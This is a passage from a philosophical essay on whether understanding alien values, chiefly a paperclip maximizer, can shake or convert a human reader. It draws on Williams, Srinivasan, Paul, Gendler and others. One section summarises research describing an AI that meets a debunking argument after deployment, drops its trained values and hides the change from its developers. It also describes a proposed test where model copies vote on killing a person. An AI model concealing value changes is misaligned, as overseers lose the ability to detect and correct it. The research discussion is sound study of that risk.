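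The proof fails here because Good assumed that an observation picks out one of several mutually exclusive answers, and what she might see at 53 overlaps with what she might see at 52. Ahmed and Salow accept that their description of her evidence is controversial. A reader's grasp of alien values would surely be inexact too, but it would mislead her in the same way only if similar possible minds nearly always called for opposite treatment, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

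Their other exception concerns risk. Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn. Many people would take a sure million dollars over a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2 to 11 and one million on the rest. Yet most people switch to the gamble if both options pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100. Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, the two choices become identical, so they can't keep both preferences. In at least one of the two cases, they will expect that the information could make them willing to take an option they now reject, which gives them a reason to avoid the information. This pattern of preferences violates expected utility theory, though some decision theorists think it is rational. But people with these preferences might avoid a weather forecast for the same reason, so the problem isn't specific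 to learning about non-human value systems.

Imprecision is more relevant. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that on plausible existing decision theories, Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an agent who must predict one quantity after learning another, and who always guards against the worst of the probabilities she considers possible. She would pay to avoid learning the other quantity first, whereas a purely subjective Bayesian, who has a definite probability for everything, should never ignore information. Teddy Seidenfeld takes this as a sign that something is wrong with her strategy.

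Our reader is probably closer to the imprecise agent than to the Bayesian. She has no exact probability that a stranger is a paperclip maximizer, and her jumble of human drives is hardly an exact utility function. So the theorem may not apply to her even if her values are perfectly stable. Still, the harm in these cases is a decision that looks worse by her own standards, rather than a change in what she wants.

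Some exceptions involve an agent who has predicted what the learner will do. In the Middle Knowledge case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would choose if you had no evidence about them. Without evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. But if you read a note from a friend who names the right box 90% of the time, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Skyrms describes a similar problem for evidential decision theory, on which agents judge an act by how good a sign it is. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. An agent who follows the theory refuses a free look inside because she knows that after looking she would take the $1,000 as well, which is a sign that the closed box is empty. Our reader's situation would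 resemble these cases only if an alien mind could predict her rather well.

### Acting on an answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow propose a principle that holds up in both of their counterexamples. A rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She doesn't need to learn the answer herself. Our reader could ask a neighbour to find out what the newcomer wants, and then open the gate to a trader or build the wall against a maximizer. She would expect the full 7.5 with no chance of coming to love paperclips. She could also avoid the sleepless nights, as long as she didn't learn what the neighbour had found or whether the wall had been built.

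This wouldn't help if the maximizer attacks whoever investigates it. It also moves any risk of conversion to the neighbour, who could decide to let the maximizer in. So the arrangement helps only if the neighbour is harder to convert than our reader, or if our reader can instead use a simple device that responds to the answer and has no goals to change.

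## Losing confidence in one's own values

Reading about the paperclip maximizer might weaken our reader's confidence in her own values, even if it doesn't make her care about paperclips. Suppose she had always thought that cruelty was simply wrong, and that anyone clever enough would see it. Now she learns that a mind far cleverer than hers could understand cruelty perfectly and not care. She still cares about the same things, but less firmly, which could matter when acting on them requires sacrifice.

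A person's loss of confidence in her values may be justified, if she has learned something that gives her a real reason to doubt them, or unjustified, if she has only been unsettled. Either can happen with or without distress. She might lie awake over an argument she rightly rejects, or cheerfully drop a belief she had good reason to keep.

### How reflection could destroy ethical knowledge

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could lose moral knowledge by reflecting on it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he called this a "notably un-Socratic conclusion", since Socrates thought that examining one's beliefs was the way to gain knowledge. Williams's argument is about what he called thick ethical concepts, such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, "Bernard Williams", 2006).

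Moore (2003) explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that a thick concept both describes and evaluates. An accusation of infidelity is false if the accused never broke any agreement, so the facts constrain how people use the word. But the word also gives people reasons to act. Williams denied that anyone could separate out a purely factual version of the concept. He thought that people who use a thick concept well can have ethical knowledge, since the facts can make their judgements true.

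People can use an ethical concept only while they share the outlook that gives it a point. Bernard Williams's example is chastity. As people learned more about history and human nature, they stopped believing some of the things that had made chastity seem important, and modern societies have drifted away from the concept over roughly the past two centuries. A historian can still understand what villagers in 1700 meant when they called someone chaste, and can see that they applied the word correctly. But she no longer judges people in those terms, so she can't have the knowledge that the villagers expressed with them. Williams added that people can't recover a concept they have lost in this way while they remember what led them to give it up.

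An account of the paperclip maximizer might do the same to brutality if people thought that brutality mattered because every intelligent being would recoil from it, since the orthogonality thesis implies that this belief is false. But most people who call a beating brutal are thinking about the person being beaten, and the paperclip maximizer has no bearing on that. Williams was also describing a change in whole societies. If the reader stopped using the word, everyone around her would still be using it.

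### The charge of incoherence

Critics have objected that Williams's claim doesn't make sense. Nobody can know something false, so if the historian says that the villagers knew a certain woman was chaste, she seems to be saying that the woman was chaste. But then the historian still has the knowledge she has supposedly lost.

Moore draws a deeper objection from Williams's own book on Descartes, where Williams says that knowledge is of what is there anyway, whoever is looking. So if two societies with different thick concepts both have knowledge, there must be some way to explain how their judgements fit together in one world. Explaining this requires standing back from the judgements and reflecting on them. If the judgements are knowledge, they must therefore be able to survive reflection.

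Moore replies that a person can see that a judgement is knowledge without being able to make that judgement. He compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who points out that "cats" has four letters is mentioning the word, not talking about cats. Similarly, the historian can mention the concept of chastity, and explain why the villagers were entitled to apply it, without applying it herself.

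Moore also suggests that reflection can move people out of an ethical point of view, much as the passage of time moves them out of a temporal one. In 1950 people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but the same judgement would be false if we made it today, because our place in time has changed. Saying "before 1969, no one had walked on the moon" doesn't express their knowledge either, because what they knew had nothing to do with 1969.

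The analogy helps explain how knowledge could be lost, but not why it should be impossible to regain. Nobody can return to 1950, but people do return to moral outlooks they once gave up. Moore is more sceptical about this part of Williams's view. His best case for it is a community that divides people in a way it thinks matches a genetic difference, then discovers that there is no such difference. It is hard to see how the community could confidently draw the distinction again while remembering what it had found out. That seems right when a concept rests on a specific factual mistake, but an account of a paperclip maximizer doesn't reveal such a mistake in the concept of brutality.

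### Real and notional confrontations

Williams distinguished two kinds of confrontation with a foreign outlook. A confrontation is *real* if people could adopt the outlook. They would have to be able to live by it in their own circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality, and to make sense of the change by comparing it with their old outlook, as far as the two can be compared. A confrontation is *notional* if people know about the outlook but could not adopt it. For example, an accountant today could not live the life of a medieval samurai, although she can read about it.

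Williams used the distinction to defend a limited kind of moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. Relativists often conclude that every society should tolerate the values of every other. Williams called this "vulgar" relativism and thought it incoherent, because it treats the demand for tolerance, itself a moral claim, as binding on every society. In his own "relativism of distance", he claimed only that there may be no point in calling an outlook right or wrong if it is too far from ours. He thought science was different, because a scientific theory is right or wrong no matter how remote the society that believes it.

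A paperclip maximizer seems to present a notional confrontation in Williams's sense. Someone who tried to live by its values would have to treat her meals, her sleep and her children purely as inputs to paperclip production, and no human being could keep that up. The confrontation would remain notional even if the maximizer were nearby and could hurt her, because the test is whether she could live by its values. She could still find those values abhorrent and fight it. Williams never thought that relativism should stop people from resisting values that threaten them. If a surgeon rewired her brain so that she cared only about paperclips, she might end up living by the maximizer's values, but they still wouldn't be a real option in Williams's sense, because she couldn't make sense of the change as the result of comparing the two outlooks.

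Less alien values might be a real option for humans. A social species might care about its young as people do, but raise them in common and be scandalised that human parents favour their own. Humans could adopt some of its values, and might wonder whether they should. So if Williams is right, a very strange outlook is less likely to shake our confidence in our own values, because it doesn't compete with them. It still could, because even an outlook that nobody could live by might start a person thinking about why she lives by her own.

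### Anxiety about where values come from

People often begin to doubt their values when they discover that their beliefs depend on arbitrary features of their background. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls the resulting unease *contingency anxiety*. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, describes *genealogical anxiety*, the worry that discovering the origins of our beliefs, values and concepts will cast doubt on them. She imagines a "shadow me" who grew up differently and values what she disvalues, which raises the question of whether the shadow might be the one who is right.

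People have long used imaginary non-human minds to provoke this worry. Srinivasan quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. This suggests that the Greeks would have believed in human-looking gods whether or not there were any. It doesn't prove that the gods don't look human, because inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is a mistake, called the genetic fallacy.

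Srinivasan thinks the best way to turn the anxiety into an argument is to appeal to safety, though she doubts that the argument works. A belief is safe if the method that produced it couldn't easily have led to a false one, and on this view only safe beliefs count as knowledge. If our reader had grown up in another culture, she might easily have learned contrary values, so her own values seem unsafe. But this assumes that her method was to believe whatever her culture taught her. The reader could answer that her method was to reflect on her experience, and there is no neutral way to decide between these descriptions. The argument also threatens to undermine itself. Srinivasan remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety requirement if they trained at Oxford in recent years, so their belief in it would be unsafe too.

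The argument is even weaker when it starts from a paperclip maximizer, because safety depends on what could easily have happened. Our reader could easily have been born in another country, but she could hardly have been a paperclip maximizer, so she would learn very little from its existence about how easily her own thinking might have gone wrong.

Srinivasan still thinks the anxiety reveals that someone who holds on to her values, and thinks people with other backgrounds are mistaken, has to believe she was lucky in her background. Sometimes that is easy to believe. We know the appearance of design in nature is misleading partly because we were born after Darwin explained it. William Paley, who argued that nature had a designer, died before Darwin was born, and would presumably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. In moral disputes there is often no evidence that would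 persuade the other side, so each side can only say that it was lucky because its beliefs are true.

Srinivasan adds that this can feel arrogant, and that claims to be the lucky ones have often helped to justify domination. But she distinguishes real people who disagree with us from the brains in vats that philosophers imagine, whose experiences are all illusions. Brains in vats don't exist, so calling them unlucky insults nobody. The same is true of paperclip maximizers, as long as nobody has built one.

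### Whether a merely possible agent disagrees with us

Mogensen defends the Disagreement Hypothesis, which says that if contingency anxiety ever comes with a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly, that is because of the significance of disagreement. He argues that the hypothesis can accommodate two difficulties. The first is that some cases of contingency anxiety don't appear to involve disagreement. The second is that if disagreement alone provides the reason for doubt, it becomes unclear why it should matter that arbitrary influences shaped our beliefs.

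It is hard to say whether a paperclip maximizer disagrees with us in a way that counts, because nobody has ever met one. Someone could deny almost anything, including that the Earth is round, so if merely possible dissenters counted against our beliefs, we could hardly be confident of anything. But it would be odd if only actual dissenters counted. If a plague killed everyone who thinks eating meat is wrong, the survivors would not have a better case for eating it.

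Perhaps what matters is whether careful, well-informed people would tend to reach the opposite conclusion. Real dissenters, living or dead, are evidence that they would, but an imaginary dissenter isn't, because whoever imagined it also chose what it thinks. A novelist can invent a brilliant doctor who believes that smoking is good for the lungs, but that gives readers no reason to believe it too.

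Even a real paperclip maximizer might not disagree with our reader about anything, since on Yudkowsky's account it only answers factual questions. It would want something different, but two passengers who both want the last seat on a bus don't contradict each other either. Some philosophers think that moral judgements express attitudes, and they might count this clash as a moral disagreement, but it would still give her no evidence that she was mistaken.

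Charles Darwin described creatures that pose a harder problem for our reader. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that if people had been reared in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, these people have a moral belief, and it appears to conflict with ours. A relativist would say that it doesn't, since each belief is true relative to its own standpoint. Others might say that duties depend on circumstances, and that killing brothers really would be right in a hive. But if we met such a species, and its members had thought about ethics as carefully as we have, our reader might have a reason, on Mogensen's hypothesis, to be less sure of her values.

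### Evolutionary debunking arguments

The bee example also suggests that people condemn fratricide only because evolution happened to make them that way. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its origin had nothing to do with its truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this kind of argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

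According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and it favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, whether or not it is morally true. Joyce and Sharon Street have aimed arguments like this at our moral beliefs as a whole. Other philosophers have narrower targets. François Jaquet, for instance, argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, and that this debunks the preference.

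Learning about alien values makes evolutionary debunking arguments more vivid without adding a premise to them. The arguments depend on how humans evolved, which our reader could look up in a biology textbook. The paperclip maximizer didn't evolve, so it is even less relevant than the bees. If she drops her values after reading about it, the account may have prompted her to think of a debunking argument without strengthening it.

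The arguments are also highly controversial. Srinivasan's worry about self-defeat applies here, since evolution shaped the minds that judge whether a belief is justified. Street herself still accepts that some things are right or wrong, but concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so a species with a different history would have different moral facts. Etiquette works the same way, and nobody thinks we are wrong about table manners just because other customs would have given us different ones. Dale and Saad warn that this may not be a complete defence, because someone could try to use the same kind of argument to debunk the view that moral facts depend on attitudes.

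Dale and Saad worry mainly about what debunking arguments might do to an AI. Suppose developers give a powerful AI good values, but it never encounters a debunking argument in training. Once in use, it finds one online, accepts it and abandons some of those values. It might then hide the change, so that nobody could reverse it. This could happen even if the argument was bad.

They don't think developers could prevent this by keeping the arguments from the AI. The premises are scattered across huge amounts of text, and a capable system could put them together. It might also notice that someone had removed the arguments, and infer that they were good reasons to change its values. Training it to accept only the sound arguments could also go wrong. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species, because that favouritism has tribal origins, might go on to reject the special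 importance of friends and family. It could also start asking where its own values came from. It would find that humans helped choose them, and that humans often influence one another's values with little regard for the truth.

Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different philosophical views, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They also sketch a test in which three copies of GPT-4, each playing someone with a different moral theory, would see fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger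 budget, and the system would fail if all three voted yes. Their paper shows how an argument could change an AI's values, but they report no results from such a test and don't establish how likely such a change is.

### Lewis's warning

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned that people could lose their values by coming to see those values as natural objects. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao and thought cultures all over the world had recognised. He imagined a future generation of "conditioners" who no longer believe in it and can give later generations whatever values they like. He compared older teachers, who passed on a morality that bound them too, to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses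 Lewis's book at length in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

Lewis thought the conditioners would have nothing to guide them. They might want to do their duty, but they would see the sense of duty as something they could produce or leave out. As he wrote, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expected them to fall back on their own impulses, above all their desire for pleasure.

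Our reader has no such power, but a book about many possible value systems could put her in a similar position. Human conscience would be one entry among hundreds. If she used her conscience to decide which entry was best, she would be judging all the entries by the standards of one of them.

Carlsmith thinks someone who could reshape her own values could still use them, without any confusion, to decide whether to change them. If she wondered whether to give up loving joy and start loving cruelty, she could refuse because the change would lead to more cruelty and less joy. She would be judging by her present values, but if there is no Tao (Lewis's term for objective morality), people have never had anything else to judge by, and learning to alter their values wouldn't change that. Carlsmith also complains that Lewis mostly tries to frighten people into believing in objective morality. Even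 if life without it were as bleak as Lewis says, that wouldn't show that it exists.

Carlsmith takes one of Lewis's worries seriously. A logger who sees a tree only as timber will cut it down, and its beauty will be lost. Similarly, people who come to see their values as raw material might destroy something precious while trying to improve it. They would do this because they had stopped noticing its value, not because an argument had shown it was worthless.

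### Values without universal endorsement

Yudkowsky agrees that human values are one possibility among many, but he sees this as a reason to look after them. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He thinks most possible minds would lack this dislike, along with most of what people care about. So if people stop acting on their values, nothing else is likely to act on them.

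Yudkowsky also addresses people who think it bigoted to prefer human values to alien ones. The wish to be fair to alien minds is itself a human value, and the paperclip maximizer doesn't share it. If our reader stepped aside out of respect for the maximizer's point of view, she would sacrifice all her other values to this one, and the maximizer would make more paperclips. Yudkowsky writes that he felt less ashamed of the values that seemed "provincial" once he understood that even his most cosmopolitan ones came from human history.

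*What Would You Do Without Morality?* asks readers whether they would still drag an unconscious child off the train tracks if they were given a convincing proof that nothing is right or wrong. The sequel, *The Moral Void*, suggests that they probably would. It then asks them to imagine that morality is written on a stone tablet somewhere in the structure of the universe, and that the tablet says "Pain Is Good". Anyone who would wish it said something else already cares about pain, regardless of the tablet.

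One commenter answered that he would believe the tablet and call his intuition mistaken, because that is what "morality" means. He added that if he could write his own tablet, so could a psychopath. This is a fair point, because nothing Yudkowsky says would help our reader prove a psychopath wrong, let alone a paperclip maximizer. But she might not need to. Yudkowsky is addressing people who think they need every possible mind to agree with them before they can act on what they care about.

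Williams made a similar point in reply to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who was troubled that liberal values are an accident of history. According to Srinivasan, Williams argued that people are not "unencumbered intelligences" choosing among all possible outlooks. In his view, the same history produced both them and their outlook, so they have no reason to be disappointed that they hold it. Srinivasan accepts this but adds that although people have to start from their current outlook, they can come to hold a different one.

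People who lost confidence in their values might not go on as before. *The Moral Void* describes a 1966 experiment in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army kills everyone in Jericho. He asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly, and 66% of the children fully approved. Another 168 children read the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% approved. The children who read about Joshua hadn't lost confidence in morality. They may have thought that God had settled the matter, or sided with their own people. But if changing the names can make so many children approve of a massacre, we shouldn't be too sure that sympathy would survive a change of mind about morality itself.

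### Which losses are harms

Distress is a harm even if the thought behind it is confused. If a reader sleeps badly for a month because she is troubled that a cleverer mind might not care about cruelty, she has been harmed, though what she learned might be worth it.

An unjustified loss of confidence is also a harm. The person gives up something she had good reason to believe, and she may treat people worse as a result. An account of a paperclip maximizer probably weakens people's values most often in this way, since it gives most people no real reason to doubt them. The loss can also be hard to undo. As Srinivasan points out, someone who still holds a belief can use it to argue that she was lucky in her upbringing. A woman who is sure that cruelty is wrong can say that her parents taught her the truth, but she can't say this once she has stopped being sure.

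A justified loss of confidence isn't a harm in itself. If our reader used to think every intelligent being would share her values, and has learned that this is probably false, she understands the world better than before. Some such losses also do a great deal of good. Many people are better off because their societies stopped judging women by their chastity, and if Jaquet is right, animals would be better off if people stopped favouring their own species. Williams thought confidence was good, but not the most important good.

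Even so, a justified loss of confidence can lead to harm. Suppose she kept her promises because she thought any rational mind would see that she had to. If she gives up that mistaken belief and starts breaking her promises, her friends will suffer. Persuading her of the mistake again wouldn't help. But she might notice that she also dislikes letting her friends down, which is a reason to keep her promises even if a paperclip maximizer wouldn't share it.

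## Coming to share values by understanding them

So far, our reader has at worst come to hold her own values less firmly. Judged by her current values, it would be worse if working out what the paperclip maximizer wants led her to want it too. Nobody has shown that understanding alone can do this. But people do come to share one another's values, and philosophers have described several ways this happens.

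### Company and imitation

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who cares only about serious things. He could join in when his friends joke, but he thinks it would waste time. Still, he would like to be slightly less serious, and his friend Gail seems to have the balance right. He expects his preferences will gradually come to match hers if he spends more time with her. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more.

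Giang and Aneri would live or work among people who hold the values, while our reader has only a description of them. Giang also admires Gail before he starts to copy her. A role model hazard, the risk that a bad example corrupts us, seems to need something like that admiration, and there is little to admire in the paperclip maximizer except perhaps its persistence.

Paperclips might be more attractive if nicer people cared about them. In his essays on AI and otherness, Carlsmith imagines a sect called the humans-who-like-paperclips, whose members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, but spend most of their wealth on paperclips and stack the boxes in their back yards. Someone who moved in next door might help stack them, and after a few years she might be pleased to see a full garage.

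That wouldn't prove that she had adopted their values. Carlsmith thinks decent people give some weight to what others, including aliens, want, and help them when it requires little sacrifice, without taking on their preferences. One way to tell is to ask whether she would still care how many paperclips there were if the whole sect moved away. If she wouldn't, her concern had been for her neighbours.

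### Predicting a mind from the inside

Our reader can predict what the maximizer will do just by working out which plan yields the most paperclips. This gives her no reason to want paperclips herself, just as predicting where a river will flow gives her no reason to want to go the same way.

People usually predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If our reader does this with the maximizer but keeps her own wants, she will wrongly expect it to spare the cathedral, because she would. To predict it better, she has to reason for a while as though only paperclips mattered, and perhaps some of that way of thinking could stay with her afterwards.

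The philosopher David Velleman distinguishes imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz from imagining being Napoleon seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that the second kind would remove every first-personal trace of the imaginer, and is probably impossible. If so, our reader always keeps some of her own point of view while simulating another mind. This gives her some protection, although a perspective could influence her even if she never fully occupies it.

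Elisabeth Camp's work on fiction suggests how understanding values could lead someone to share them. She defines a perspective as "an open-ended disposition to notice, explain, and respond to situations", and thinks that readers take on the perspectives that narrators prescribe. These dispositions can last after the reader finishes the book. Someone who spent a week predicting what a paperclip maximizer would do might start noticing how much wire there is in an ordinary street. They could do so without wanting paperclips, just as medical students notice symptoms everywhere without wanting anyone to be ill.

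Fiction can also change what people believe about right and wrong. Tamar Gendler points out that readers import facts from the real world into a story and export things they learn from it. A reader of a realistic novel about doctors may learn more about thyroid disease and also come to think that workplace romances get complicated. Kathleen Stock cites *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as a novel meant to give readers new moral beliefs. Such novels show readers what a situation would be like and leave them to judge it. They appeal to sympathies that readers already have, but readers have no similar sympathies for an account of the maximizer to appeal to.

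### Experiences that change what people care about

Some changes of value come from living through something. A *transformative experience*, in the philosopher L. A. Paul's sense, teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Tasting durian for the first time teaches her what it is like but doesn't change her core preferences or goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that hearing it "smells like dead rats" won't tell her what the fruit is like or how much she will value it. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, teaches people what it is like and often reorders what they care about.

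In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul also imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all become vampires already, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But they are judging it as vampires, who may now love the dark and find sunlight vulgar, so you can't tell from their enthusiasm whether the change was good for the people they used to be.

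Most of Paul's examples involve something happening to the person, such as becoming a vampire, while our reader is only learning about the maximizer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of possible transformative experiences includes religious conversion, university education and art. Transformation can also happen slowly. A coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms nobody, but after decades together two people may have become quite different. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, also argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually. So years spent studying a value system might transform someone even if an afternoon's reading couldn't.

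Philosophers disagree about how much someone can learn without being transformed. If Paul is right, our reader can't learn from a book what it is like to live for paperclips without living that way herself. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can work up gradually from babysitting to an idea of what parenthood is like. If Kind is right, our reader might learn a great deal about the maximizer's point of view without being converted. Both views are fairly reassuring, but neither rules out that repeatedly and vividly imagining a life could itself change people, which would make the danger greater.

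### Imaginative resistance

Readers accept flying cars and talking mice in a story, but they tend to balk when an author tells them that something cruel was right. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* illustrates it with a story by Brian Weatherson, in which Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver, Craig, shoots them, and the traffic speeds up again. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing. Readers take the author's word that the shooting happened, but they don't take his word that it was right.

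In 1757, David Hume wrote that he could enjoy old poems in which princesses carry water from the spring, although princesses in his day did not. But he wrote of poems that describe vicious conduct without condemning it, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments".

Hume's sentence leaves open whether readers can't imagine such things or won't, and later philosophers disagree. Kendall Walton thinks they can't, because whether an act is wrong depends on what happens in it, and readers may be unable to make sense of a world where the same killing, done for the same reason, is right. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, thinks they mostly won't. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and argues that readers can imagine even this by attending to one part at a time. So impossibility can't be what stops them from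 imagining that Craig is right. She thinks they refuse because they suspect the author of asking them to adopt a way of looking at the real world that they don't want.

If Gendler is right, imaginative resistance protects readers from exactly the harm at issue, but only while they stay unwilling, and a skilful author might wear them down. On Walton's view, the protection seems firmer, since no author can persuade readers to do what they are unable to do. Camp's view lies in between, because she thinks that people resist alien perspectives for many reasons, and not always voluntarily.

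Other philosophers doubt that there is anything special to explain. Stock argues that readers only lack a context in which the verdict would make sense. In one standard example, a story says Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Stock suggests that readers may find this easier to imagine if every girl in Giselda's town faces unspeakable slavery. Her critics reply that this changes the story, since the original gives no reason except that the baby was a girl. But Stock's point is worrying even if she is wrong about the puzzle, because people who want to make cruelty look acceptable often supply a context too.

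An accurate account of the maximizer may not provoke any resistance. Our reader can easily imagine that the maximizer would take a hospital apart for its steel, and she would resist only if she were also told that this was the right thing to do. Resistance is therefore a useful sign of where modelling values ends and adopting them begins, but she can learn everything in the account without feeling any.

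Even when a story does ask for approval, readers don't always refuse it:

- They can end up on the side of a thoroughly bad character. The encyclopedia's examples are Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, and the cannibal Hannibal Lecter. Audiences resist at first, and Anne Eaton thinks that overcoming this resistance is part of the artistic achievement.
- They may not notice that there is anything to resist. In the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a boy of fourteen runs away to live alone in the woods. His father finds him months later, is impressed and goes home the next day. Bradford Skow accepted this when he first read it, and thinks most readers do, because the story never raises the question of whether the father is behaving well.
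- They may resist less in some genres. Shen-yi Liao and colleagues (2014) found that the same morally deviant claim could provoke different reactions depending on the genre. People expect realistic fiction to follow ordinary morality, but they don't expect it of an Aztec myth. Most readers meet alien values in science fiction, so they may have their guard down.

Readers can also resist values that deserve consideration. A slaveholder in Hume's time would presumably have resisted a poem that praised a slave revolt. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences forgive wicked heroes more readily than wicked heroines because the heroines break gender norms as well as moral ones. In one experimental study, resistance depended on how weird a claim was, whether or not it was a moral claim. So if aliens had discovered something important about right and wrong, readers might resist it simply because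 it was strange.

### Whether very alien values could tempt anyone

Gregory Currie's theory of imaginative resistance gives one reason to think that paperclips couldn't tempt anyone. He distinguishes imagining that something is so from imagining wanting it, and argues that to imagine wanting something, a person needs some real desire to build on. Our reader has no desire for as many paperclips as possible. Nils Franzén argues similarly in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021) that people set aside many of their beliefs when they engage with fiction but keep their emotional attitudes. If our reader can't feel any enthusiasm for paperclips even in her imagination, she is unlikely to come to value them.

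However, the paperclip example is a poor test of whether alien values in general are tempting. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky chose something as empty as paperclips partly to stop his audience from sympathising with the maximizer. A species that prized loyalty above everything, and would let strangers starve to help a friend, would be much easier to sympathise with, because most people value loyalty to some degree.

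Alien values might also be harmless because they are too hard to understand. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien researcher called aAlice who studies humans. She notices that people speak differently in public than in private, and when emotional than when calm. Members of her own species are most sincere when they are emotional and in public, so she assumes that humans are too. The evidence seems to support this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, yet they go out of their way to serve them, which fits the praise better than the mockery.

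The humans try to correct her. They take her aside and explain calmly that people are usually more honest in private. She agrees politely but changes nothing, because she has learned not to trust what humans say in private. They then try shouting it in a public square, but they sound unnatural because they are faking the emotion. She concludes that insincere statements stay insincere when people shout them. Her theory is now even more elaborate, and the humans are even less likely to talk her out of it.

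Armstrong argues that no amount of behaviour reveals what a creature wants unless the observer also assumes something about how its wants affect what it says and does. Humans mostly share these assumptions and don't notice them. Commenters on the post objected that aAlice could run experiments, for example to find out when people lie about facts she can check. In reply to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said that experimental psychologists already start with roughly the same theory of mind as the people they study. He claims only that two alien species may need stronger assumptions than we expect before they can understand each other, not that the problem is unsolvable.

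If our reader misunderstood an alien species as badly as Alice misunderstands humans, she might still admire the values she thought she saw and adopt them, even though the aliens don't hold them. That might harm her, but it wouldn't be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because what she learned was false.

Armstrong also mentions that anthropologists often join in the life of a culture because they can't learn enough by asking questions. Researchers might have to do the same to understand an alien species. A researcher who lived with it for ten years, ate when it ate and took part in its quarrels would be under the pressures that change Giang and Aneri, and would have years to develop a taste for what it valued. So the strangeness of alien values may protect casual readers much better than it protects the few people who understand them well.

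### By whose standard a change is bad

Suppose our reader does come to care about nothing but paperclips. She may call the change a harm beforehand, because it conflicts with her old values, and a blessing afterwards, because it fits her new ones. It isn't obvious which judgment should decide whether the change harmed her.

Asking her afterwards is not enough. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people it steers would judge afterwards, on careful reflection, that it made them better off. Pettigrew imagines that the government nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay child-free. He knows from talking to parents that he would probably come to love the child and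 be glad he adopted. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though it pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed his wants to match.

Another of his cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is more disturbing. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child and wouldn't exchange it for any other. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but her future gladness is a terrible reason to conceive now.

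We could instead judge the change by the values she held before it. By that standard, coming to share the maximizer's values would harm our reader, but reading *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would also harm a slaveholder if it led him to free the people he owns. He would be horrified to learn beforehand that the book would have this effect, but nobody else should regard his horror as a reason to keep it from him.

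### Gandhi and the one per cent pill

A person's present values can also fail to protect them when the change comes in small steps. The LessWrong post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* adapts Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him a murderer. In the post's version, someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be extremely peaceful and could use the money to save lives, so the bargain looks good by his own values and he accepts.

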